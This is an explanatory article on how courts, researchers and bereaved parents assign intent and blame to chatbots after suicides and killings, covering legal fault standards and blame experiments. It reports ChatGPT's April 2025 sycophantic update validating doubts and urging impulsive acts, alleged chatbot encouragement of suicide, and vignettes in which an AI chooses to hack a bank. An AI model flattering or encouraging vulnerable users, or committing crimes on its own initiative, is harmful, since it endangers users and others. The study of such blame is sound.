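# How courts, media and parents attribute intent and agency to chatbots

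## What it means to blame a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best known today, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Character.AI's companion characters, run on large language models, which are statistical models that developers train on enormous quantities of text. Several deaths and violent crimes have followed conversations with chatbots, and relatives, reporters and lawyers have said that the program groomed, coached, lied to or encouraged the user. These verbs describe what one person does to another. Anyone who uses them about a chatbot is making an attribution, a judgement that a particular person, company or machine caused an outcome, meant it, or is to blame for it. Nobody can sue or jail a chatbot, so an attribution to one has no legal effect until someone redirects it to a person or company.

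Four cases recur below. According to *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), Sewell Setzer, a Florida teenager, killed himself in 2024 after forming an intense, emotionally dependent relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods (Ayanian, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*). Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and a December 2025 lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. Two people died in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, and the accused gunman had used ChatGPT beforehand.

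### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every word or word-fragment that could come next in a conversation. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Developers first train the model on a large and varied body of writing. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's next steps. Its staff fine-tune the base model on ideal replies written by humans or existing models. They then have the model write its own replies, rate them, and adjust the model to make highly rated replies more likely. The ratings combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Engineers call this preference training when the ratings stand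 in for human preferences.

The public uses more than a bare model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) counts wrappers, tools and external memory among the components that shape a deployed product's behaviour. A company can help give the program a persona by placing standing instructions ahead of every conversation. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company designed ChatGPT's default personality to be "useful, supportive, and respectful of different values and experience". On Character.AI the persona is a character, often written by another user. With a memory feature, the user feels as if he is talking to someone who remembers him, because the product saves details from earlier chats and adds them to the text the model uses to predict its replies in later ones.

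All this can lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, even against the facts or the user's interest. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI traces the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward signal, and together the adjustments weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory feature made the effect worse in some cases. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and users in a small trial liked the new version, so the company launched it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing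 the release. By the company's account, no employee wrote the harmful replies or intended them.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training produces sycophancy. This matters for blame because, if the tendency comes from human ratings, a company can say that its users asked for it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that preference training, commonly done through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), strengthens the tendency, and cites earlier work suggesting that ratings favour agreeable replies. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured three small open models at each stage and found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. By the end of fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training, and preference training raised the score in only four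 of nine comparisons. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of sycophancy. Every base model they tested deferred to wrong claims in the user's question, but abandoning a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent until later training.

Both studies used small models. Yang and colleagues also concede that many of their fine-tuning examples came from large commercial models that had undergone preference training, so human tastes may have influenced their models indirectly. Still, the developer chooses the training text, the sample replies and how much weight a thumbs-up carries. OpenAI accepted that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

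### The ladder of fault

Lawyers grade fault largely by state of mind. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, has four grades, which Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks from most to least culpable: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *General requirements of culpability* (2022), a person acts purposely if it is his "conscious object" to cause the result. LawShelf, a provider of online law courses, uses a hypothetical case to show how purpose differs from knowledge. Wilma bombs an aeroplane to kill Fred and Betty, and all hundred people on board die. She killed Fred and Betty purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly, because she did not want those ninety-eight to die but knew that they would.

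"Intent" has a broader meaning in tort than in the Model Penal Code. In the Code, "with intent" means only "purposely". In tort, the law of civil wrongs under which families sue for damages, a person who knows that harm is substantially certain to follow also counts as intending it, so Wilma intended all hundred deaths. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, note that intentional wrongs justify broader liability, fewer defences and punitive damages. Civil law also includes strict product liability, which makes a seller pay for harm from a defective product even if the seller meant no harm and was careful.

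| Rung | What the accuser has to show | An imaginary chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The defendant wanted the harm | Managers want users to hurt themselves |
| Knowledge | The defendant was practically certain that harm would follow | Managers know that a particular user is about to act on the replies, and let the session run |
| Recklessness | The defendant saw a serious, unjustified risk and went ahead | Staff warn that the model agrees with suicidal users, and managers release it unchanged |
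| Negligence | A reasonable company would have foreseen the risk and taken more care | Nobody checks how the model answers suicidal users |
| Strict product liability | The product had a defect, and the defect caused the harm | The design is dangerous, whatever anyone knew |

Direct evidence of a state of mind is rare, so judges and juries usually infer it from conduct and circumstances. The April 2025 update shows how the same facts can suggest different levels of fault. OpenAI says that its staff had discussed the risks of sycophancy "for a while" before the release, which a plaintiff's lawyer would call awareness, a step towards recklessness. It also says that no release test measured sycophancy, which sounds more like negligence. A plaintiff would need other evidence to connect the update to a particular injury.

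### Who can carry the blame

People can blame the chatbot, the company that built or deployed it, the user or the victim. The user and the victim are the same person in a suicide, but they were different people in the Soelberg killing. Laypeople readily blame the machine. In one experiment by Carro and Lagnado, participants blamed an AI system more than its user when the system had chosen the harmful means.

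A court cannot hold a chatbot liable because a chatbot is not a legal person, meaning a human or other entity that can sue, be sued and owe damages. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reproduces Shruti Rajagopalan's explanation that, for two millennia, such persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law can locate, question, prosecute and replace. A chatbot has no such officeholders. It also has no money, so a judgment against it would not compensate anyone.

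In 2017 the European Parliament suggested the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Gervais and Nay think personhood is the wrong solution, and they separate two questions that the proposal conflates: who can hold rights and duties, which they call status, and whose intention and responsibility the law recognises in an act, which they call attribution. Judges can refuse a machine any status and still treat its output as the act of the company that deployed it, much as an employer is responsible for what an employee does.

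The worse outcome is that no one can be held responsible. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, call this an attribution failure, in which the developer lacks the state of mind that the law requires, the user is too far removed from the decision, and the system cannot owe anything. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, describe the same problem. If liability depends on intention and a program has none, then people might escape liability by using a program in place of a person. They propose holding the people behind the program to objective standards, such as reasonable care, instead of looking for a guilty mind in the machine. When a language model invents crimes for a real person, they argue, it should be compared to a defectively designed product rather than a reckless journalist. They would also let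 the law presume, where necessary, that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. This presumption is openly a legal fiction, and human beings and their companies would still be liable.

### Whether a chatbot can intend anything

Everyday talk of a chatbot's intentions mixes three claims: that the chatbot has intentions, that people can predict it well by supposing it does, and that its maker had them. The second claim relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. An observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In Dennett's example of a chess program, it is easier to say that the program "wants" to protect its queen than to trace its code.

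Researchers disagree about how much follows from successfully predicting a system's behavior by attributing beliefs to it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, treat this approach as a practical device that implies nothing about what the system really is. But *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett as holding that any system successfully predicted this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On that reading, there is little difference between having beliefs and being predictable as a believer.

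Some researchers have tried to define intention by behaviour alone. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says that an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if a guarantee that some other action would also cause it would make that other action just as good for the agent. Alice waters her plants so that they grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have set the fire if the car had been certain to burn anyway. This definition allows intention to be tested without access to a mind, by fixing the outcome in advance and checking whether the behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, the goal of making a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit. It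 stopped hinting when the user said "banana" and continued when the user said "apple".

Gervais and Nay looked for persistence, which courts treat as a sign of purpose in human defendants. In fifty trials, they had an AI agent build a small web server while they broke its tools in random order. The agent changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. Chiappetta and Mahari propose scoring systems from 0 to 4 on each of five traits (purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence) and averaging the scores, though they have not yet validated the scale. In their view, a high score reflects designers' choices about memory, planning and tools.

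The first objection to Ward and colleagues' test comes from a result they report themselves. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused the same request once the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him, but the mention of C-4 may have triggered the refusal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that the intentional stance is often useful for language models but finds it much harder to apply to them than to people or animals in some cases. A change of context easily alters a model's apparent beliefs, and a model may treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, so an observer may be measuring the intention of a character the model is playing.

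*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) raises a more basic objection, arguing that words have meaning only when a speaker intends to refer and to communicate, and that a model has no such intentions. Freire and colleagues report a reply from the scholar Attah, who finds a weak communicative intention in a system's freedom to select among outputs. They themselves see no strong evidence of genuine intentionality. They also warn of the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot whose users believed it understood them because of superficial cues, and add that better dialogue could strengthen this impression without making it more accurate. *Six misconceptions about large language models* proposes reserving words such as "belief" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles.

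Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of a word. A system can steer a conversation towards a result, and an experimenter can test whether it does, but such a test does not settle the question of guilt. In the banana experiment, a human typed in the goal, which is relevant to blame.

*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that courts treat a system's engineered purpose, above all the objective that its training optimises, as evidence of the developer's state of mind. Gervais and Nay similarly hold that where a manufacturer deliberately designs a product to induce reliance, the design choice can substitute for proof of intent to harm. As in the example of Bob's garage, such evidence has limits, since a reward for user approval shows only that a company wanted approval. If a deluded user approves of replies that confirm his delusion, the damage is a side effect that nobody aimed at, as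 with Alice's car. A tort judge could still call it intended, but only on proof that the company was substantially certain it would happen.

### One sentence, four readings

Freire and colleagues point out that even "ChatGPT says" treats the program as an agent. A relative who says "The chatbot encouraged him" goes further, because people who encourage someone normally want him to continue.

Read as a charge against the chatbot, the sentence means that the program was trying to bring about the act. To test this, an investigator would need to recreate the conversation with the same model version, persona and memory, then vary the outcome as Ward and colleagues did and see whether the replies changed. For instance, the investigator could state that the man was now certain to act. Replies that only mirrored his mood would not be evidence of an aim. Even if the test did show an aim, that finding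 would not give the family anyone to sue.

A claim against the company concerns a product and the people who released it, and what the family must prove depends on the standard of liability. To show purpose, they would have to prove that managers wanted the death, which is unlikely because the business depends on its users. For negligence, they must show that a reasonable company would have foreseen replies of this kind and done more to prevent them. For strict liability, they must persuade the court to treat software as a product and show that it had a defect, such as a danger built into the design that a safer feasible design would have avoided. They must also prove causation. In a California negligence case, Ayanian explains, that means showing that the company's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. Chat logs record what the program produced, but the family needs other evidence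 to show what the user would have done without it.

Blaming the user makes the chatbot's encouragement only a circumstance in which he made his own decision. A prosecutor would take this view after an attack on other people, such as the Florida shooting. The prosecutor has to prove the attacker's own state of mind, and the chat log that a relative cites against the chatbot can serve as evidence of planning. Defence lawyers may use the same log to argue that he was deluded.

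When the person who died was the one typing, a company's lawyers can present him, rather than the chatbot, as the one who acted, by saying that he raised the subject, asked for help with it and ignored the warnings. They would have to prove that he failed to take reasonable care for himself, or contest causation by arguing that he would have died anyway. A sixteen-year-old's age counts against expecting an adult's care from him. The argument doesn't work against Soelberg's mother, because the conversations were her son's.

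## How people divide blame between an AI, its user and its maker

Relatives, newspaper readers and potential jurors form views about who is to blame long before a court hears a case. To study these views, psychologists ask volunteers to read short fictional stories, or vignettes, in which a machine does harm, and then rate everyone involved. The results can seem contradictory. In one experiment, participants rated the AI almost twice as high as its user as a cause of the harm. In another, participants gave the AI less than a tenth of the responsibility.

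### The path model of blame

Much of this research draws on *A Theory of Blame* by Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), which distinguishes blame from anger and from judging an act wrong. People can be angry about the weather, and they can call an act wrong without saying why. Blame is directed at a person or group, and anyone who blames publicly owes others grounds for it, which Malle and colleagues call warrant.

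Their path model of blame treats the judgement as a series of questions. Each answer determines what the observer considers next.

1. Did something happen that broke a norm? People usually notice this by intuition, according to the review *Moral judgment as information processing*.
2. Did an agent, meaning a person or a group, cause it? If not, the observer may feel angry or sad but has nobody to blame.
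3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, what were the agent's reasons? Blame is slight if they justify the act and greatest if they do not.
5. If it was unintentional, should the agent have prevented it, and could the agent have done so? Malle and colleagues call these obligation and capacity.

Suppose a chatbot tells a suicidal user that nobody would miss him. An observer who thinks the program meant it will ask about its reasons and find none that excuse it, while one who thinks it meant nothing will ask who could and should have prevented the reply. The most likely answer is the company that built and tested the product, though some people will think of the user's family. The model of blame describes judgements about one agent at a time, but it suggests why beliefs about a machine's intent can affect both who gets blamed and how much.

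The order of the questions can change. According to *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), new information can change an observer's earlier answer and lead them to the other path. Spellman argues in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that the process may run in both directions and repeat. On that view, someone who already blames a company might more readily conclude that it caused the death. Niemi and Young (2014) suggest in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape* that the cases they study may be exceptions to standard models of blame.

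It is hard to judge whether a machine acted intentionally, because an observer who thinks it did has to credit it with some sort of mind. Psychologists call this mind perception and divide it into two dimensions, agency (planning, self-control) and experience (pain, pleasure). In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) measured perceived agency by asking whether an AI is aware of its surroundings, can plan and can make intentional decisions, and perceived experience by asking whether it can feel emotions and has a personality. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants in the first study gave the AI systems an average of 2.5 for agency and 1.6 for experience.

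Small cues in how a robot looks or behaves can affect how much people blame it. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes earlier experiments in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failed task. They also gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when that behaviour had nothing to do with the task.

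### The bank-hacking experiments

Carro and Lagnado ran five online studies with British and American adults. In their basic story, a man named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", without mentioning a bank or a crime. The system works out for itself that hacking is the best way to do this and breaks into hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, with losses in the millions. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses, could have foreseen them and deserved blame for them. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

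The 50 participants in Study 1 rated the AI higher than the user for both causation (80.4 against 42.2) and blame (78.4 against 45). When explaining their ratings, they cited intention or foresight in 26% of responses, autonomy in 20% and a broken norm in 18%.

Study 2, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. When Henry told it to get the money by infiltrating the bank's accounts, the order reversed, and participants rated him at 82 for causation and the AI at 62.2. The gap in blame was wider, at 86.7 against 47.4. In another version, Henry only confided that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI chose both the goal of raising money and the crime. Participants rated the AI about the same as when it had chosen only the means.

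In the version of Study 2 where Henry ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses were about equally unlikely without him and without the AI, yet they rated him as a much greater cause. The basic legal test for causation is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and by that test the two would be about equal. Ordinary judgements of cause appear to include some judgement of fault.

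However, the stories differed in wording as well as in facts. The version with the explicit order describes Henry as "a malicious user", while in the basic story the AI "took the initiative" and made its decision "autonomously". Participants therefore did not have to work out whether the AI had chosen anything, which is the point in dispute in a real chatbot case.

Study 3 (160 people) swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. Participants now blamed the human more in both versions. Across the two studies, the human received more blame than the AI for the same conduct. A human who thought of the hacking himself scored 93.9 for blame, compared with 73.8 for an AI that did so. A human who gave only the vague instruction to make money scored 49.7, compared with 25.9 for an AI.

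The version in which the AI tells Henry to hack the bank is closest to the accusation that a chatbot encouraged someone to do harm. Participants rated Henry's blame at 87.1 and the AI's at 57.3. This result applies better to a user who attacks other people, as Soelberg did, than to a teenager who kills himself, because Henry robs others rather than harming himself.

Study 4 (160 people) added the developer to the story. In one version, the developer's own tests had shown that the system could identify banking systems and suggest attacks on them, but the developer released it anyway to outpace competitors. Henry then ordered the hacking. Participants gave him and the developer similar ratings as causes, and thought the developer was the best placed of the three to foresee the harm. In the other version, the developer had not tested the system properly, and Henry made his vague request and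 went grocery shopping while the AI worked. Participants rated the developer and the AI about equally as causes. Henry's causation rating was 38.1, compared with 50.9 in Study 2, which had no developer. The AI's rating was only slightly lower than in Study 2, so adding the developer mostly reduced Henry's rating.

Releasing a system after a bad test result is close to recklessness, while failing to test it is closer to negligence, a less serious fault. Carro and Lagnado found no significant difference between the two versions in how much participants thought the developer had caused the losses or deserved blame for them. The comparison is rough because Henry's conduct changed too, but the result suggests that laypeople may care less than lawyers do about what a company knew.

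In Study 5 (160 people), the researchers split the AI into a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the steps, and an agent component, which carried them out. When the AI side had chosen the crime, participants rated the agent component as the greater cause and gave Henry 25, half his score in Study 2. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. The table gives the average causation ratings.

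| Story | Human | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 42.2 | 80.4 | – |
| Study 2: human orders hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | – |
| Study 2: human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| Study 2: AI chooses both goal and hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 | – |
| Study 3: AI orders hacking, human does it | 84.4 | 56.3 | – |
| Study 3: AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 92.7 | 27.4 | – |
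| Study 4: human orders hacking, developer had ignored tests | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| Study 5: human orders hacking | 88.7 | language model 51.8, agent component 56.7 | – |
| Study 5: human asks for money, AI side chooses hacking | 25.0 | language model 68.7, agent component 78.4 | – |

Carro and Lagnado think perceived autonomy explains much of this pattern. A person can refuse an order, so observers hold them responsible for obeying it. A machine that carries out an order looks more like a tool, so observers blame whoever used it. Carro and Lagnado did not measure how much control participants thought each party had, so this remains an interpretation.

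### The same act by an employee, a company or a robot

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) held the act constant and changed who did it. In their story, Jarvis uses a new fertiliser on potato fields, which pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or does not. Either a dry season leaves many people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers. Each of the 513 participants read one of the twelve versions.

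Jarvis's knowledge affected participants' judgments far more than whether he was an employee, a company or a robot. In all three cases, participants judged the act wrong when he knew about the pollution but not when he was unaware of it. They blamed the company about as much as the employee. They blamed the robot somewhat less, which is consistent with the result of Carro and Lagnado's role swap, but the overall effect was small.

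The difference was clearest in the versions where people had fallen ill. Participants then blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, and they tended to blame it less than a robot that had done the same thing and hurt nobody. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, because people usually blame a human more when the outcome is worse. They favour the explanation that real harm makes people look for a human who can answer for it, but they did not test it. If they are right, a death might move blame from a chatbot towards its maker, or equally towards its user. However, Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI heavily for a harm that did occur.

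Participants also said that the robot "knew" about the pollution about as readily as they said it of the human. They did not switch to weaker wording when they could, such as saying that the robot "had information", although Stuart and Kneer had expected them to. They were more reluctant to say that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water, and the average rating for desire was below the midpoint for the employee, the company and the robot. Lay people therefore distinguish between knowing about a harm and wanting it, as the law does, even when judging a machine.

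### Blame, punishment and payment

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) asked 1,153 people in three studies about harmful AI decisions. Participants assigned high blame to both developers and users. When a system gave a plainly discriminatory reason for its decision, such as race or gender, blame increased for the developers and users but not for the machine. Blame for the machine depended mostly on whether a participant thought blaming machines made sense at all. Participants who thought so blamed the machine as much as the humans, while the rest did not blame it.

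An average can hide that kind of split. An AI might score 54 because most people gave it a middling rating or because two camps disagreed completely. Carro and Lagnado's data are consistent with two camps. In the Study 4 version where Henry ordered the hacking, causation ratings were more spread out for the AI (a standard deviation of about 35 points) than for Henry (about 19).

People can also want to punish a machine without thinking it has a mind. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) report this from two studies with 3,559 participants. The participants doubted that punishing an automated agent would deter anything or satisfy the wish for retribution, and they were unwilling to let such agents hold assets.

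People expect humans and companies to pay for harm that an AI causes. *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (Lima et al., 2023) found that participants saw both users and developers as legally responsible and expected developers to pay more. A relative who says the chatbot did it may therefore see no contradiction in expecting the company to pay.

### Whether a mind in the machine protects the company

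Joo's experiments examine whether people who see a mind in an AI blame its owners less. Joo collected the data in early 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Study 1 had 180 participants and used five stories based on real incidents, including one in which a photo service labelled a user's African American friends as gorillas. Participants divided responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned 7.8% to the AI, 40.5% to the programmer and 34.8% to the company. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

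That was only a correlation, so in Study 2 Joo gave some of the 163 participants an AI with the personal profile of a tall thirty-year-old man who had a dog and liked coffee, hiking and Star Wars. These participants blamed the AI more than a control group did (3.0 against 2.4 on a seven-point scale). They did not blame the company any less. Its score was slightly higher (6.0 against 5.6), though that difference could be due to chance.

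In Study 3, 101 people again had to divide 100% of the blame, this time after reading about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. One version named the AI Tony and said it enjoyed playing the guitar. The AI's share was 10.2% in that version and 5.8% when it had no name. The company's share was 23.2% with Tony and 29.5% with the nameless AI, while the programmer's share was no lower with Tony. The differences in the AI's and company's shares were only just significant on a one-tailed test, which is more lenient than a two-tailed test.

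Joo concludes that people hold the company less accountable when they perceive a mind in the AI. The evidence is thin, because this effect appeared only when participants had to split a fixed total of blame, where a larger share for the AI leaves less for the others. Joo urges caution for the same reason. The format has some relevance to law, since juries that divide fault also use percentages, but they cannot assign any to a chatbot.

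All this assumes that people see a mind in the chatbot, and many users do not. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people a chatbot's apologies for a confusing booking time, an invented citation and career advice based on a gender stereotype. Participants also rated how much chatbots in general control their actions and are responsible for them, giving an average of 2.5 out of 7. In their written explanations, 39.5% described chatbots as programmed code that cannot act, and 30.8% pointed to the humans behind them.

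These participants were familiar with the technology, since 145 of them used ChatGPT. But the mistakes were minor, and the fictional user was satisfied with every correction. The participants might speak differently about a chatbot after a death.

### Why the findings differ

Autonomy accounts for some of the disagreement. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants blamed a robot without autonomy about as much as they blamed environmental factors, and an autonomous robot almost as much as a human. But it also cites a study in which people assigned more responsibility to partners they perceived as having less agency. In Carro and Lagnado's Study 2, participants blamed an AI that chose its own goal no more than one that chose only the means. Autonomy may work more like a threshold, in that observers may care whether the machine chose the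 harmful step but care little about how independent it was otherwise.

Norm-breaking is hard to separate from autonomy in these stories. When Henry innocently asks for money, the AI both chooses the crime and commits it. When he orders the hacking, the AI is no longer acting independently and he is no longer innocent. Either change could explain the difference in ratings. Chatbot conversations mix the two in a similar way, so observers may care a good deal about who first raised the subject of suicide or violence.

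How much people blame an AI also depends on who else they can blame. Stuart and Kneer's participants rated Jarvis alone, whereas Carro and Lagnado's rated an AI beside a user who had done little wrong. Joo's participants could also blame a programmer, a company or a government. These options can't fully explain the results, because in Study 4 the AI that chose the crime still scored 73.3 for causation when the story included a developer. People may simply blame an AI more for deciding to rob a bank than for mislabeling a photograph.

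Results in other settings are equally mixed. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports that people blamed AI and human advisers similarly for bail decisions, and explains this by the path model's causation step. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that driverless-car experiments have found both less and more blame for automated drivers than for human ones. Together, these findings don't support a general rule about whether people blame machines more than humans. At most, a lawyer could conclude that the ratings depend heavily on how someone tells the story.

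### What vignettes leave out

No participant in these experiments was asked to judge a death that followed months of conversation with a chatbot. Most volunteers read a short account in which the facts were already settled, gave their ratings anonymously and had nothing at stake. Carro and Lagnado warn that what people say they think in such studies may not match what they would do.

Jurors work under different conditions. They take an oath, hear evidence from both sides, receive instructions on the law and have to defend their views to one another before they agree on a verdict. Having to defend their views resembles the warrant that Malle and colleagues say public blame requires. It might weaken a first impression that the machine was responsible, or strengthen that impression if most of the jury shares it. Some distortions probably survive in a courtroom. Stedtler and Leventi note that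 people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, and jurors in a negligence case always know the outcome.

Parents differ even more from the volunteers. They knew the person who died, and they may have read messages in which the chatbot addressed their child by name. Those messages make it much easier to see a mind in the chatbot than a line about coffee and hiking does. Parents can also be blamed themselves. Carro and Lagnado mention parental oversight as one possible contributing factor in the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. The path model's last question is who should have prevented the death and who could have, and a parent may be asking that about himself.

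## What parents say the chatbot did

About a week after his son Adam's death, Matthew Raine searched the boy's iPhone, expecting to find bullying or an online dare gone wrong. He found months of conversation with ChatGPT about suicide. *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that Raine, who had thought of the program as a study aid, read for hours and told his wife Maria that "Adam was best friends with ChatGPT." Maria reacted differently, saying "ChatGPT killed my son" after she began reading the conversation herself.

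When the father testified to a US Senate subcommittee on September 16, 2025, he described both a relationship, as he had before, and an act, as the mother had. He said a homework helper had "gradually turned itself into a confidant and then a suicide coach."

### Reading the log

Megan Garcia also formed her view after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, at 14. eNCA's *Death of 'sweet king'* reports that she became convinced of the chatbot's role after discovering hundreds of exchanges he had with it over nearly a year. The chatbot played a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia recounts his last night in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), the official record of the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing. Sewell asked how the chatbot would react if he could "come home" immediately. It replied, "Please do, my sweet king." Garcia takes "home" to mean death,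 because he had confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot. A program playing a romantic character could produce the same line without representing that second meaning. Her lawyers have read other messages from his final minutes, but she has not, because the company claims them as trade secrets.

A Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe, and whose son survived, found his Character.AI conversations about six months after he first cut himself. One exchange about self-harm dated from exactly the time of that first incident, and she said he had never hurt himself before. The matching dates support her view that the chatbot gave him the idea, though a boy already in distress might also have raised it with the chatbot.

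Charbel Habib is a civil engineer in Lebanon whose son Mathias, 15, died in April 2026. Mathias left a video that made Habib suspect at once that something was wrong. According to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), Lebanese security forces examined the boy's devices, and the family heard nothing for three months. Habib then found American lawyers.

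Parents also reinterpret what they saw at the time. Adam avoided his father for the last month or so of his life, and Matthew Raine thought his son was angry with him until he found another explanation in the logs.

### What the counts can prove

Several parents use word counts to support their interpretation of what the chatbot did. In *Written Testimony*, Matthew Raine (2025) told senators that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times more often than his son Adam. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reports that Adam mentioned it 213 times. In *Questions for the Record*, his later answers to senators, Raine (2025) treats the comparison as proof that OpenAI built a product to keep Adam talking.

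The total is weak evidence because it counts encouragement together with warnings and helpline messages, and because ChatGPT tends to write far more than its users do. Tuquero (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quotes a message of about 30 words from Adam that received a 384-word reply.

The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that *The Washington Post* counted 74 warnings against suicide and 243 mentions of one method in ChatGPT's replies, using account data from the Raines' lawyers. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. The order of events matters most here, and these totals don't show it. A helpline message might have ended the discussion of suicide, or it might have come just before more help with his plan, as Raine alleges.

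Habib's count is smaller but better in one respect, because one of the words he counted in the chat log also appears in his son's own writing. He told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) that "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", the Greek word for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three sessions. Mathias had written on the back of a painting that "the flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN". The lawsuit also mentions that Mathias had been reading a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, which is another possible source of the word.

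### How the accounts reach the public

Much of what the public knows about these conversations came through the families' lawyers. Meetali Jain, who founded the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, represents Garcia and Habib and worked on the Raines' lawsuit. Having lawyers in common may explain some of the vocabulary the families share. In a press release about the Habib case and two others, Tech Justice Law (2026) accuses ChatGPT of "predatory manipulation". Habib's own statement in the release is milder. He says that AI is beneficial to humanity, that a few conversations convinced his son he could not live a good life, and that he sees no reason for a company to engage with children. In a later interview, though, he called ChatGPT "toxic" and "a destroyer".

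Lawyers also choose the excerpts. The Raines declined to give *The New York Times* the full transcript. OpenAI calls the published portions selective and has filed the whole record with the court under seal. In a court filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argues that a full reading shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that Adam had reported suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. Because the record is sealed, outsiders cannot check either side's reading against it.

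The parents testified to the Senate under oath, which gives their words some weight, but nobody cross-examined them. The chairman, Josh Hawley, had invited company executives, who did not come. The parents can vouch for what they read and saw. The claim that the chatbot caused a death remains an allegation until a court decides it. Jonathan Singer, a suicide-prevention expert, told *The New York Times* that suicide is "rarely one thing".

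### The vocabulary of blame

The parents use several words for what the chatbot was, and each carries a different assumption about intent.

| Word | How a parent uses it | What it implies about intent |
|---|---|---|
| Groomer or predator | Garcia says chatbots "sexually groomed" Sewell | A hidden purpose, with kindness as the means |
| Coach | Matthew Raine says ChatGPT coached Adam towards suicide | A wish for the pupil to succeed, though the goal may be the pupil's own |
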